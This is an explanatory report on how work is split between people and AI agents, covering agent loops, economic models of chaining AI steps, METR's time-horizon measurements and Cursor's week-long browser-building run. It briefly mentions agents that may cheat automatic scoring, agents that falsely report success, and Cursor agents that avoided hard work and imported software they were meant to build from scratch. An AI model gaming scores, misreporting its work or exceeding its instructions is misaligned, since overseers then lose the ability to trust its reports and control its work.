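# How work is divided between people and AI agents, from choosing the goal to deciding the job is done

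## The stages of a job and the decisions each one needs

When people and AI agents divide a job, software that acts on its own does some parts and a person does the rest. Economists study what each arrangement costs, engineers study how people and automated systems perform together, and philosophers ask which choices people should keep. The subject became more important in practice once language models, the programs behind chatbots, could operate other software and so carry out many steps in a row. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its own staff use AI, its systems can now do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person who hands over several days of work at once has fewer natural chances to correct it than one who asks for a paragraph, so the timing of those chances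 matters more.

### What an agent is and how it runs

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, conclude that it still lacks a standard definition. They note that OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. This vagueness causes problems for users. They cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

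Defining an agent by how it runs avoids most of this dispute. An agent is an AI model run in a loop. It acts through tools, receives the result and acts again until something ends the loop. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a command on a computer.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, called the harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without requesting another tool, and control returns to the user. Bolin calls everything from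 the user's request to that message a turn, and a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's description file. The model requests a command that prints the file, works from the output, and eventually reports that it has added the diagram. The user replies that something is missing from it, and a new turn begins with the whole history in the prompt.

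The closing message often answers the request, but Bolin notes that it may also be a question for the user. Either way, the basic loop ends with a text message, and it has no separate test of whether the work is done. People can settle some matters beforehand. For example, the opening prompt in Codex includes instructions on when to ask permission before running a command and which folders the model may write to. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and the agent continues from that.

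### Goals, tasks and steps

A goal is the outcome somebody wants from the work. A task is a piece of work that somebody hands over or takes on as a unit, and it starts with a request and ends with a result. A step is the smallest unit of work in a job that has to be completed in sequence, and a task may have one step or many.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), an economic study of automation, illustrates these units with a data scientist's job, which has five steps: define the business question, find and fetch the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present the findings. The job produces nothing unless every step is done, so a good report cannot make up for missing data.

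Demirer and colleagues allow three ways of doing each step. A person can do it manually, without AI. It can be augmented, which means that AI does it and a person checks the output. Or it can be automated, which means that AI does it and the output goes into the next step unchecked. In their illustration, the data scientist defines the question and presents the findings manually. AI fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist checks only the draft. An AI chain is a run of consecutive AI steps like this, where a person checks only the last output. The chain reduces the five steps to three tasks for the person: posing the question, getting an acceptable report out of the AI, and presenting it.

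On this account, a firm sets the boundaries of a task when it divides the work, and where it sets them depends largely on the cost of checking. These boundaries also determine what the person sees. Suppose the agent's database query leaves out every customer who has closed an account. The data scientist never reviews the query, so they can notice the omission only if a figure in the finished chart looks odd.

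### The decisions around the work

Demirer and colleagues take the list of steps as given. That is reasonable in a model of production costs, but it leaves out several decisions the job requires. Suppose the data scientist works for a retailer whose customers have started coming back less often.

Someone must first decide what to work on, in this case that the decline deserves a week of study when other problems are waiting. Someone or something must also start the work. A manager may ask for the study, or a monitoring program may trigger it when the numbers drop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, and allows that the user may be another AI agent. So a job can start without a person, although a person usually starts it.

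During the work, the agent will run into problems it cannot settle alone. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent researching the economic effects of generative AI that reaches a paywalled article and notifies the user, who decides the article is not worth the trouble. The agent has to judge which problems to raise, because raising all of them would save the user little effort and raising none could lead it to build the whole analysis around a gap. Deciding when to stop takes similar judgment. The agent could always run one more robustness check, but if the retailer's records cannot answer the question, more work on them is wasted.

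The last decision is whether to accept the result. Vivek Haldar, who writes about AI agents, calls the phrase "human in the loop" a cop-out because it leaves open whether the person is approving the final result, the steps the agent took, its interpretation of the goal or the evidence it relied on. A data scientist can find the draft report clear and approve it without knowing whether the agent took "coming back less often" to mean fewer returning customers or longer gaps between orders, which may not be clear from the report. Haldar also asks whether a person who has clicked "approve" a hundred times could still rescue the job when the agent fails on the next attempt.

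These decisions can also be divided into planning and execution, a distinction that Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses to study sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern how to carry out the plan, which in coding means which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Anthropic had an AI classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session, sort them into these two kinds and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. A user can plan the work in detail without writing any of the code. In one of the paper's examples of an expert user, an accountant who has never used Python tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the month-end case that the script mishandles.

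Each of the data scientist's five steps contains decisions of both kinds, as the retailer's case illustrates.

| Step | A planning decision | An execution decision |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Whether to study lost customers or smaller orders | How to word the question |
| Fetch the data | Which customers and years the study covers | Which database query to run |
| Build the analysis | Whether to compare regions or compare periods | Which software library to use |
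| Draft the report | What the report must establish before it is complete | Where to place the charts |
| Present the findings | Which recommendation to put forward | How to lay out the slides |

Planning and execution are harder to separate in practice than in a table. The query that drops closed accounts looks like a technical choice about how to fetch data, but it also changes the question, since the retailer wants to understand the customers who left. An agent that controls only execution can therefore make a planning decision that nobody noticed was open. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends keeping research and planning separate from implementation because an agent that goes straight to writing code may solve the wrong problem.

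Deciding what counts as "done" is part of planning, and a person can do it at the outset. If the data scientist specifies that the report must account for closed accounts and that a colleague must be able to reproduce every figure, the agent has a definite standard to work towards. Without such criteria, the agent in effect sets the standard itself when it stops.

### Six phases of AI research

Five steps suit one person's project, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a whole research organisation more finely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, wanted to know how close AI is to doing AI research. It worried that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. A list of everything the work involves shows which parts of the job a rising test score covers and which it doesn't. O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations,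 describes about 1,000 jobs, but too coarsely for this purpose. For example, its first entry for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

Epoch AI therefore compiled more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases, which OpenAI has since used to sort its researchers' use of agents:

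- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, the hardware beneath them, and the service that users reach.
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployments and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each phase has its own inputs and outputs. "Run", for instance, might take a benchmark and its supporting software as input and produce final results. It includes monitoring a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong. Epoch AI also rated every task from 0 to 5 by how far it thinks current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement.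 Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that a list based on human workflows could miss important work if AI systems come to do research differently. For example, they may not need memos summarising results.

The data scientist's steps fit this scheme fairly well. Defining the question belongs mostly to "decide", fetching data and writing the analysis to "build", and presenting to "communicate". The six phases also allow for recurring decisions. "Decide" includes choosing what to continue, so it comes up again whenever results arrive, whereas the five-step job has no step for considering whether to drop the project. At OpenAI, staff still choose the research aims themselves, which naturally happens at the beginning, but they also decide later which findings and proposals deserve more work and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

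The findings also depend on how finely a study divides the work. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times, and it divided work more finely where it calls for "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a training method. A coarser list would give routine work and hard judgment a single automation score that describes neither.

### Levels of automation

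Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. It distinguished four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action) and let designers set a level for each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system could gather data with no human help and still leave the choice of action to its operator. The paper also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The framework is still useful for asking who does what at a given moment, but it is less useful for an agent that passes through all four functions hundreds of times in a single turn. Setting a level for each function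 does not determine how many steps the agent may take between human checks, or who decides when it should ask for help or stop.

Feng and colleagues base their newer scheme for agents on the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They apply these roles to one agent, keeping its model and tools the same. When the user is the operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user plans and drives the work. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and works over long stretches, and the user gives preferences and feedback but may have no way to take over directly. Autonomy in this sense is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run unattended on simple work. One role will seldom suit a whole job. The data scientist, for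 example, may want to be the operator while defining the question but only the approver of the report.

Because an AI's autonomy need not match its ability, three questions about any part of a job need separate answers. The first is whether AI can do the part reliably enough, which success rates on comparable work help to answer. The second is whether handing it over is worthwhile after counting the time spent on instructions, checking and repeated attempts. A step that AI does well may not be worth handing over if checking it takes as long as doing it. Conversely, Demirer and colleagues show that a firm can save money by giving AI a step that a person would do more cheaply in isolation. The third is whether people ought to keep the part even if AI does it well and at low cost. Feng and colleagues give the example of a language learner, for whom a full machine translation defeats the purpose.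 They also note that in high-stakes work, a user's absence can leave it unclear who is accountable.

People often mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another. For example, people made most of the planning decisions in the coding sessions that Anthropic studied. That might be because AI plans badly, because stating a goal takes less effort than correcting a wrong one, or because people want to choose for themselves. The pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

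## How the cost of checking decides which steps go to AI

Handing a step to AI still takes a person's time for instructions, checks and repeated attempts, and Demirer and colleagues built their economic model around that time. In the model, giving AI a step can save a firm labour even when that step, taken by itself, would need less labour if a person did it, because one check may cover both it and the neighbouring steps. The model addresses only which steps are worth handing over, and it takes AI's ability at each step as given.

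### What each way of doing a step costs

In the basic version of the model, one worker does the whole job at a fixed wage, so the firm wants to minimise the worker's expected time.

A step takes the worker time t^M to do by hand. If AI augments the step, the worker spends time t^A on each attempt, writing the request and checking the output. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the worker tries until one succeeds. That takes 1/q attempts on average, so the expected time for an augmented step is t^A/q. Suppose a step takes ten minutes by hand, and each attempt with AI takes four minutes to request and check. AI that succeeds half the time cuts the expected time to eight minutes, but AI that succeeds a third of the time raises it to twelve.

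The success probability is q = α^d, where α is the AI's general quality, on a scale up to 1, and d is the step's difficulty for AI. Because difficulty is an exponent, better AI makes the most difference on hard steps. Raising α from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from 90% to 95% on a step with d = 1, but from about 31% to 57% on a step with d = 11.

An automated step takes none of the worker's time, but it can occur only inside a chain of AI steps, because somebody has to check an AI step that stands alone. The worker checks each attempt at a chain once, at the end, and the attempt succeeds only if AI gets every step right. The expected time the worker spends on a chain is therefore the time needed to check its last step (t^A) divided by the product of all the steps' chances of success (q). If three consecutive steps each succeed 90% of the time and each take a minute to check, the worker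 spends an average of 3.3 minutes checking them separately and 1.4 minutes checking them as a chain. Adding a step to a chain leads to more failed attempts, but it also removes a check or some manual work.

### Why AI gets a step that people do more cheaply

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three consecutive steps. The names and the unit (minutes) in this table are only for convenience.

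| Step | Time by hand (t^M) | Time to check one attempt (t^A) | AI success rate (q) | Expected cost with AI, alone (t^A/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly step | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Hard step | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Easy step | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

Economists would usually start from comparative advantage, which here means assigning each step, considered on its own, to the worker or to AI, whichever takes less of the worker's time. The worker then does the 25-minute step and the hard 6-minute step by hand, and AI does the easy one, which takes 4.4 minutes, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps as a chain, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The chain fails about three times in four, so the worker checks about four outputs to get a good one. But each check takes only four minutes, and the worker no longer has to do 31 minutes of manual work.

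The hard step goes to AI because it lies between the 25-minute step, which AI nearly always gets right, and the quick check at the end. If the worker kept the hard step, the chain would break there, and the 25-minute step would need either manual work or its own check, each taking 25 minutes. Chaining the hard step with the easy step alone would add 10.4 minutes of repeated checking to save 6 minutes of manual work. But once the hard step is in the chain, adding the 25-minute step raises the expected time by less than a minute. Together the two additions take about 11 minutes and save 31. The firm could also end the chain at the hard step and check the easy step separately, but that would take slightly longer, at 16.7 minutes.

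Demirer and colleagues prove more generally that, however large a person's advantage at a step, some combination of neighbouring steps would make it cheaper to give that step to AI. They also prove that making AI more reliable, at the step or at its neighbours, never moves the step from AI back to the worker. In the example, if AI succeeded at the hard step about 43% of the time instead of 30%, chaining that step with the easy one would be worthwhile even without the costly step.

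Both proofs hold the rest of the workflow fixed, so they don't show which arrangement is best for a whole job. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a firm doesn't have to examine each one. It can find the cheapest way to do the first step, then the first two, and so on, reusing earlier results.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Another of their examples has four steps. Two are fairly easy for AI, which succeeds at them 70% of the time. Each takes 8 minutes to do by hand and 6 minutes to check. The other two have the same numbers as the hard step in the table. Considered separately, each of the four steps is faster by hand, because using AI would take 8.6 minutes on an easy step and 11.7 on a hard one.

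If easy and hard steps alternate, chaining doesn't help. A chain can't join the two easy steps without including a hard one, and the extra failures add more time than the chain saves, so the worker does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come first and the two hard ones follow, half the steps go to AI, even though none of them has become easier. Chaining the easy steps with AI takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand, which reduces the whole job to 24.2 minutes.

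This is a problem for forecasts based on exposure, economists' term for how many of a job's tasks AI could help with. Both versions of the job have the same exposure, but only one uses AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore propose a fragmentation index, which measures how scattered the suitable steps are. They imagine a planner who can foresee which steps AI will get right on the first attempt. The planner chains each unbroken run of those steps, unless doing the run by hand is cheaper, and does every other step in the cheaper of the two ways. The index is the expected cost of this plan.

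No real firm has such foresight. But if every check takes one unit of time, the index lies between one-eighth and five-fourths of the lowest cost the firm could achieve. Those bounds are too loose for budgeting, but they do link the arrangement of the steps to the cost. When no step is quicker to do by hand than to check, the order affects the index only through which steps are next to each other. The planner multiplies the two success rates in each neighbouring pair and adds up the products. A higher sum means a lower index. In the four-step example, the sum is 0.63 when the steps alternate and 0.79 when the easy ones come first. The proof also gives a usable rule of thumb, in which the firm keeps extending a chain while its overall chance of success remains high enough, then checks the result and starts a new chain.

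### Why better AI can change little and then a lot

Demirer and colleagues trace the effect of progress in AI by taking the hard step and the easy step from the three-step example and raising α, the AI's quality. Until α reaches 0.5, the worker does both steps by hand in 14 minutes, and improvements in AI save no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step while the worker does the hard one. The total falls from 14 minutes to about 10.3, with each improvement saving less than the one before. Above 0.92, the fastest arrangement is to chain the two steps, and the total falls from 10.3 minutes to 4 as α approaches 1, which is a larger saving than all the earlier improvements combined.

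The division of work and the value of further progress change suddenly at α = 0.92, but the time required doesn't, because the old and new arrangements take equally long there. Raising α by 0.01 saves about three seconds just below this threshold and more than a minute just above it, because above it AI has to get both steps right and the improvement affects both. AI never does the hard step under a separate check, because once α is high enough to make that worthwhile, the chain takes even less time.

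Demirer and colleagues connect this pattern to the "productivity J-curve", the slow early returns that economists have observed with steam engines, electricity and computers before firms reorganised around them. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) gives a different explanation for a similar pattern. People get better at related tasks by practising them, so after AI learns to do the first few tasks in a group, workers may keep doing some of those tasks to stay good at the rest. Output then changes little until AI can do the rest too. If Trammell is right, a firm might have a reason to keep a step manual even when handing it to AI and checking the result would cost less.

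### Evidence from records of AI use

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know whether AI could do each step, whether people were using AI for it, and where it came in the job. They got this information from two datasets.

The larger one covers about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O\*NET. Human raters had judged that access to a language model would at least halve the time needed for 44% of the tasks. Anthropic had matched conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks, and on that basis 13% of the tasks count as done with AI. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

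The smaller dataset is the Process Classification Framework, in which working groups of practitioners list the steps of business processes such as procurement in the order people perform them. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups. It has no information about AI, so the researchers copied labels from the O\*NET task with the most similar wording to each step. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match, and the researchers counted the rest as unsuitable for AI and done without it. As a result, only 4% of the steps in the dataset count as done with AI.

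The researchers first tested whether AI steps come in runs. In the O\*NET data the average run is 1.45 steps long, longer than in 1,000 random reorderings of each occupation's tasks. In the practitioners' sequences the average is 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random order. The pattern is statistically clear, but most runs are a single step and long chains are rare in this data. The pattern also weakens when the researchers drop tasks that workers perform infrequently. Runs were still longer than the random average in eleven of twelve such samples, but in only four of them was the result outside the range covering the middle 80% of random orderings.

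The researchers next tested whether people use AI more for a task when they also use it for the tasks next to it. They compared 10,708 tasks, treating tasks that involve the same kind of activity in different occupations as the same step. A task is about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it does. Comparing only within similar occupations or similar activities reduces this difference to between 4 and 6 points, so much of the raw association comes from some kinds of work using more AI throughout. After those adjustments, AI use in tasks two places away makes no detectable difference. The practitioners' sequences contained too few comparable steps for this test.

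The last test asked whether scattered jobs use less AI than clustered ones with the same exposure, and the datasets disagree. In the practitioners' sequences, a rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation goes with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In the O\*NET data, the estimates range from −0.01 to −0.09, and none differs reliably from zero. Demirer and colleagues argue that the effect appears where practitioners recorded the order of steps and gets lost where a language model had to guess it. That is plausible, but the practitioners' data has the weaker AI labels, and the effect, though always negative, varies considerably in size with how close a match the researchers require.

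To test the language model's guesses, the researchers shuffled the steps of 345 documented processes and asked GPT-5-mini to order them. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected by chance, and recovered the full sequence in 24% of cases. It did about as well on logs of real work in organisations, including fine collection and hospital care for sepsis. Some of its mistakes came from terse labels. In a log of travel expenses, it put "Request Payment" first, apparently taking it for the employee's claim, but the label referred to the finance system's request near the end. Ten differently worded prompts led to the same conclusions in all three tests. The model's orderings are therefore informative but contain many errors, and some occupations may not have a single sequence to recover.

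A more serious limitation is that none of this data records checking. These tests count a run of neighbouring tasks done with AI as a chain even if people checked every output, or if the conversations came from different people who each did one of the tasks. Neighbouring tasks may also resemble each other in ways the adjustments miss. The researchers describe their results as associations, not causal effects, and they did not test for the thresholds at which work should suddenly reorganise. The results fit the model, but a direct test would require measuring how long people spend checking, then changing either the cost of checking or the order of the work.

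### What happens to the time AI frees

In the chaining model, saving time only lowers cost. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider what happens if the worker spends the saved time on the rest of the job. The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" in 1993 for production in which one weak part can spoil the whole, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the value of the output is the qualities of those tasks multiplied together. A machine can take over a task at a fixed quality, and the worker then spreads the same hours over fewer tasks.

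*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the algebra. A worker with h hours, n tasks and productivity a produces (ah/n)^n. After a machine takes over k tasks at quality θ, output becomes θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k). Suppose the data scientist spends eight hours of a 40-hour week on each of five tasks. If AI takes over one, the other four get ten hours each and improve by 25%. If AI also matches the data scientist's quality on the task it took, output rises to 1.25^4, or about 2.4 times its old level, because the qualities multiply. Output would rise even if AI managed only a little over 41% of that quality.

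These gains are large partly because quality in the O-ring model grows in proportion to time. In practice, two extra hours on a slide deck might add very little. The model also omits checking, as the worker spends no time on a task once a machine has it. A data scientist who needs eight hours to check the AI's analysis has no extra time for other tasks. To estimate a firm's gain from AI, one would need to subtract the checking time that Demirer and colleagues emphasise before adding the improvement that Gans and Goldfarb describe.

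In both models, automating one part of a job changes the case for automating the others, so firms may adopt AI in batches. In the chain model, this happens because neighbouring steps can share a check, so the order of the steps matters. In the O-ring model, it happens because the worker's hours are limited, and time saved on one task can be spent on any other.

In the O-ring model, Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks that people keep become more valuable, and that exposure scores will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who spends less time on document review and more on strategy. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites supporting evidence: high average exposure reduces demand for labour, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase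 it as workers move to the remaining ones. Whether a firm employs more people also depends on its customers. Imas explains that if lower prices attract few extra sales, more productive workers mean fewer jobs.

Over a longer period, firms can also change which worker does what. Demirer and colleagues extend their model to this case by assuming that a worker's wage reflects all the skills the job requires, and that passing work to somebody else takes time. A university, for example, pays a professor's wage for the minutes spent wiping the board because calling someone else in would cost more. AI can widen jobs because a chain requires only the skill to check its last output, so one person can take on more steps without needing a much higher wage. But it can also narrow jobs by making handovers quicker, for instance by summarising what the previous worker did. The model doesn't predict which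 effect will be larger.

### Where the assumptions matter

Demirer and colleagues calculate a chain's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps. This is correct only if failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. In practice, a single misunderstanding can ruin several steps at once, and when failures coincide like this, the chain succeeds more often than the multiplication implies. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed 73% of the time if they fail independently, but 90% if they always fail together.

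The formula t^A/q gives every new attempt the same chance of success as the last, but an agent that failed because the database lacks the necessary records will fail again. Suppose the three-step chain always works on 26% of jobs and never works on the rest. By the present author's calculation, if the worker goes back to the 35.4-minute arrangement after one failure, the average job takes 30.4 minutes, which removes three-quarters of the saving. If the worker tries four times before giving up, the average is 39.3 minutes, which is longer than the job takes without the chain. The failures may also be the hardest cases to do by hand. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automated governance reviews, points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average.

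The chaining model also fixes the list of steps and their order. A firm that could rearrange the four-step job would save almost four minutes without better AI, but the model leaves out that option. It also leaves out steps that AI creates or makes unnecessary. Gans describes a radiologist whose job combines reading images with advising other doctors. If AI reads the images, the hospital has to decide whether the radiologist or a specialist will monitor it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that the boundaries between jobs often shift gradually as technology improves, but that standardised interfaces or a change in the number of jobs can cause an abrupt reorganisation. The chaining model is therefore most reliable over a short period, before a firm has redesigned the work.

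The most consequential assumption is that the worker's check catches every error. In the three-step example, a four-minute look at the final output has to reveal any mistake in the step that takes 25 minutes to check directly. This is realistic for some work, since running a program may quickly show whether it does its job, but much less so for an omission like the closed accounts missing from the retailer's report. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains might take longer to check, but note that chaining still saves time if the extra checking for each added step takes less time than doing that step separately. In their example, the chain still takes less time than the 35.4-minute arrangement as long as each check takes less than about nine minutes. They treat the AI's work as free, so any charge for running it would reduce that margin.

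Slower checks only reduce the saving, but checks that miss errors let bad work through. The following calculation is again this report's own. Suppose the worker accepts every good output and 10% of the bad ones. The three-step chain produces a good output 25.7% of the time, so out of 1,000 attempts the worker accepts about 257 good outputs and 74 of the 743 bad ones. About 22% of the accepted outputs are wrong. For a single step with q = 0.9, the same worker accepts 900 good outputs and 10 bad ones, an error rate of about 1%. To match that rate with the chain, the worker could miss only about 0.4% of bad outputs.

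The careless check also cuts the expected time from 15.6 minutes to 12.1, because the worker rejects fewer outputs. A manager who measured only time would conclude that the arrangement had improved. An agent that falsely reports success could make errors even harder to notice, while an automatic test could make checks both faster and stricter. More reliable AI also helps. If each of the three steps succeeded 95% of the time, the same 10% miss rate would leave fewer than 2% of accepted outputs wrong. Long chains therefore make most sense where AI rarely fails or bad results are easy to recognise, and a short expected time per accepted output isn't enough to show that either condition holds.

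All these calculations start from a product that somebody has already chosen, because without one no attempt can be counted as a success. The retailer could study why customers leave or why they place smaller orders. Each study would have its own steps and its own fastest way to divide them between people and AI. The retailer could use the model to work out which study would take less time, but not which is worth doing, so the model provides no basis for deciding whether a person or an AI system should choose the goal.

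## What agents carry out today and where people step in

A firm needs to know how often agents succeed at a step to decide whether to hand it over. Testing organisations set agents tasks to finish alone, and AI companies study records of people working with agents. Most of this evidence concerns software and AI research, where people can often check whether something works by running it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

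METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on the time a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts relatively little, becomes the task's length. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. The tasks have success criteria that a program can score, and METR staff review any runs where the agent may have cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the task's length. One way to write such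 a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one-half. With b = 1 and a horizon of 40 hours, for example, the agent would have an 80% chance at a ten-hour task and a 20% chance at a 160-hour one.

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks because the older set had become too easy to give reliable horizons above 16 hours. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports the update's main result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly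 every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year.

The week is how long the task would take someone like METR's testers, who start without knowing the project and whom METR therefore compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the code might finish in much less time. The agent usually needs less than a week too, because agents tend to finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

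A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always completes the same half of the tasks, or that it has an even chance of completing each one. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With this pattern, even unlimited attempts would complete only about two-thirds of the tasks, so the chaining model's assumption that every new attempt has the same chance of success doesn't hold.

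The exact horizons are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

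Some doublings of the time horizon are also bigger advances than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks between two and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

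A larger concern is that the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. METR designs most of them to be self-contained, with clear instructions, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The November update included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

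### A week-long software project and a test on office work

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a project far larger than METR's tasks. A system of agents at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, spent a week building a web browser and needed no human intervention once the run started. The agents made about ten million tool calls and most of the project's commits (saved changes to its code), peaking at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin says the work was almost entirely runnable.

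The browser was a research project that Cursor never meant outsiders to use. Lin expected flaws in the code and gives no measure of how well the browser displays real websites. The high output also depended on tolerating errors. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole system, with many agents trying to fix it at once. Cursor therefore let agents commit work with small errors and relied on other agents to repair them. Lin suggests that such a system would need a final round of fixes before any release.

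The week-long run also came after many failed designs. A single agent working from its own plan lost track of what it was doing. Cursor then let agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, but 20 of them did only as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided the hard parts of the project. In the final design, a top-level planning agent was responsible for the whole goal and split it into pieces. It could pass large pieces to other planners and small ones to workers, which reported back when they finished. Agents therefore made many planning decisions during the run, such as which part of the browser to build next and how to divide it.

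Nobody intervened during the week, but people had shaped the project heavily beforehand through their instructions, which they revised between runs. At first they told the agents to implement web standards, and the agents spent time on features that few sites use. The agents were also supposed to build the browser from scratch, but they imported existing software until later instructions listed what they must not use. One early version had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin attributes to the original specification.

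The run also doesn't show that the agents had a time horizon of a week or more. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work divides easily among many people. The parts of a browser depend on each other more than those problems do, but hundreds of agents could still work on different parts at once. The models Lin names, such as GPT-5.2, are now well behind the best available.

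In office work, current models still fall short of what an employer would accept from staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two models in the title, which lead its general index of AI ability. Output below this standard may still save an employee time if correcting it is faster than starting afresh. But a person has to read it closely to find the mistakes, whereas a coding agent can run the program and fix some mistakes before anyone looks. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result fits METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge the work as a whole.

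### Who makes the decisions in coding sessions

Tests like these show what agents can finish, but not how people choose to use them. For its June 2026 study of planning and execution decisions, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A little over half the sessions involved writing, fixing or testing code. The rest involved tasks such as running software, analysing data and writing documents.

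On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest. These averages could come from many sessions in which Claude planned a little or from fewer in which it planned nearly everything.

A typical session had about four exchanges. Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. Even when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, which concern how the work is done, Claude took about eight actions per prompt. It took about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions.

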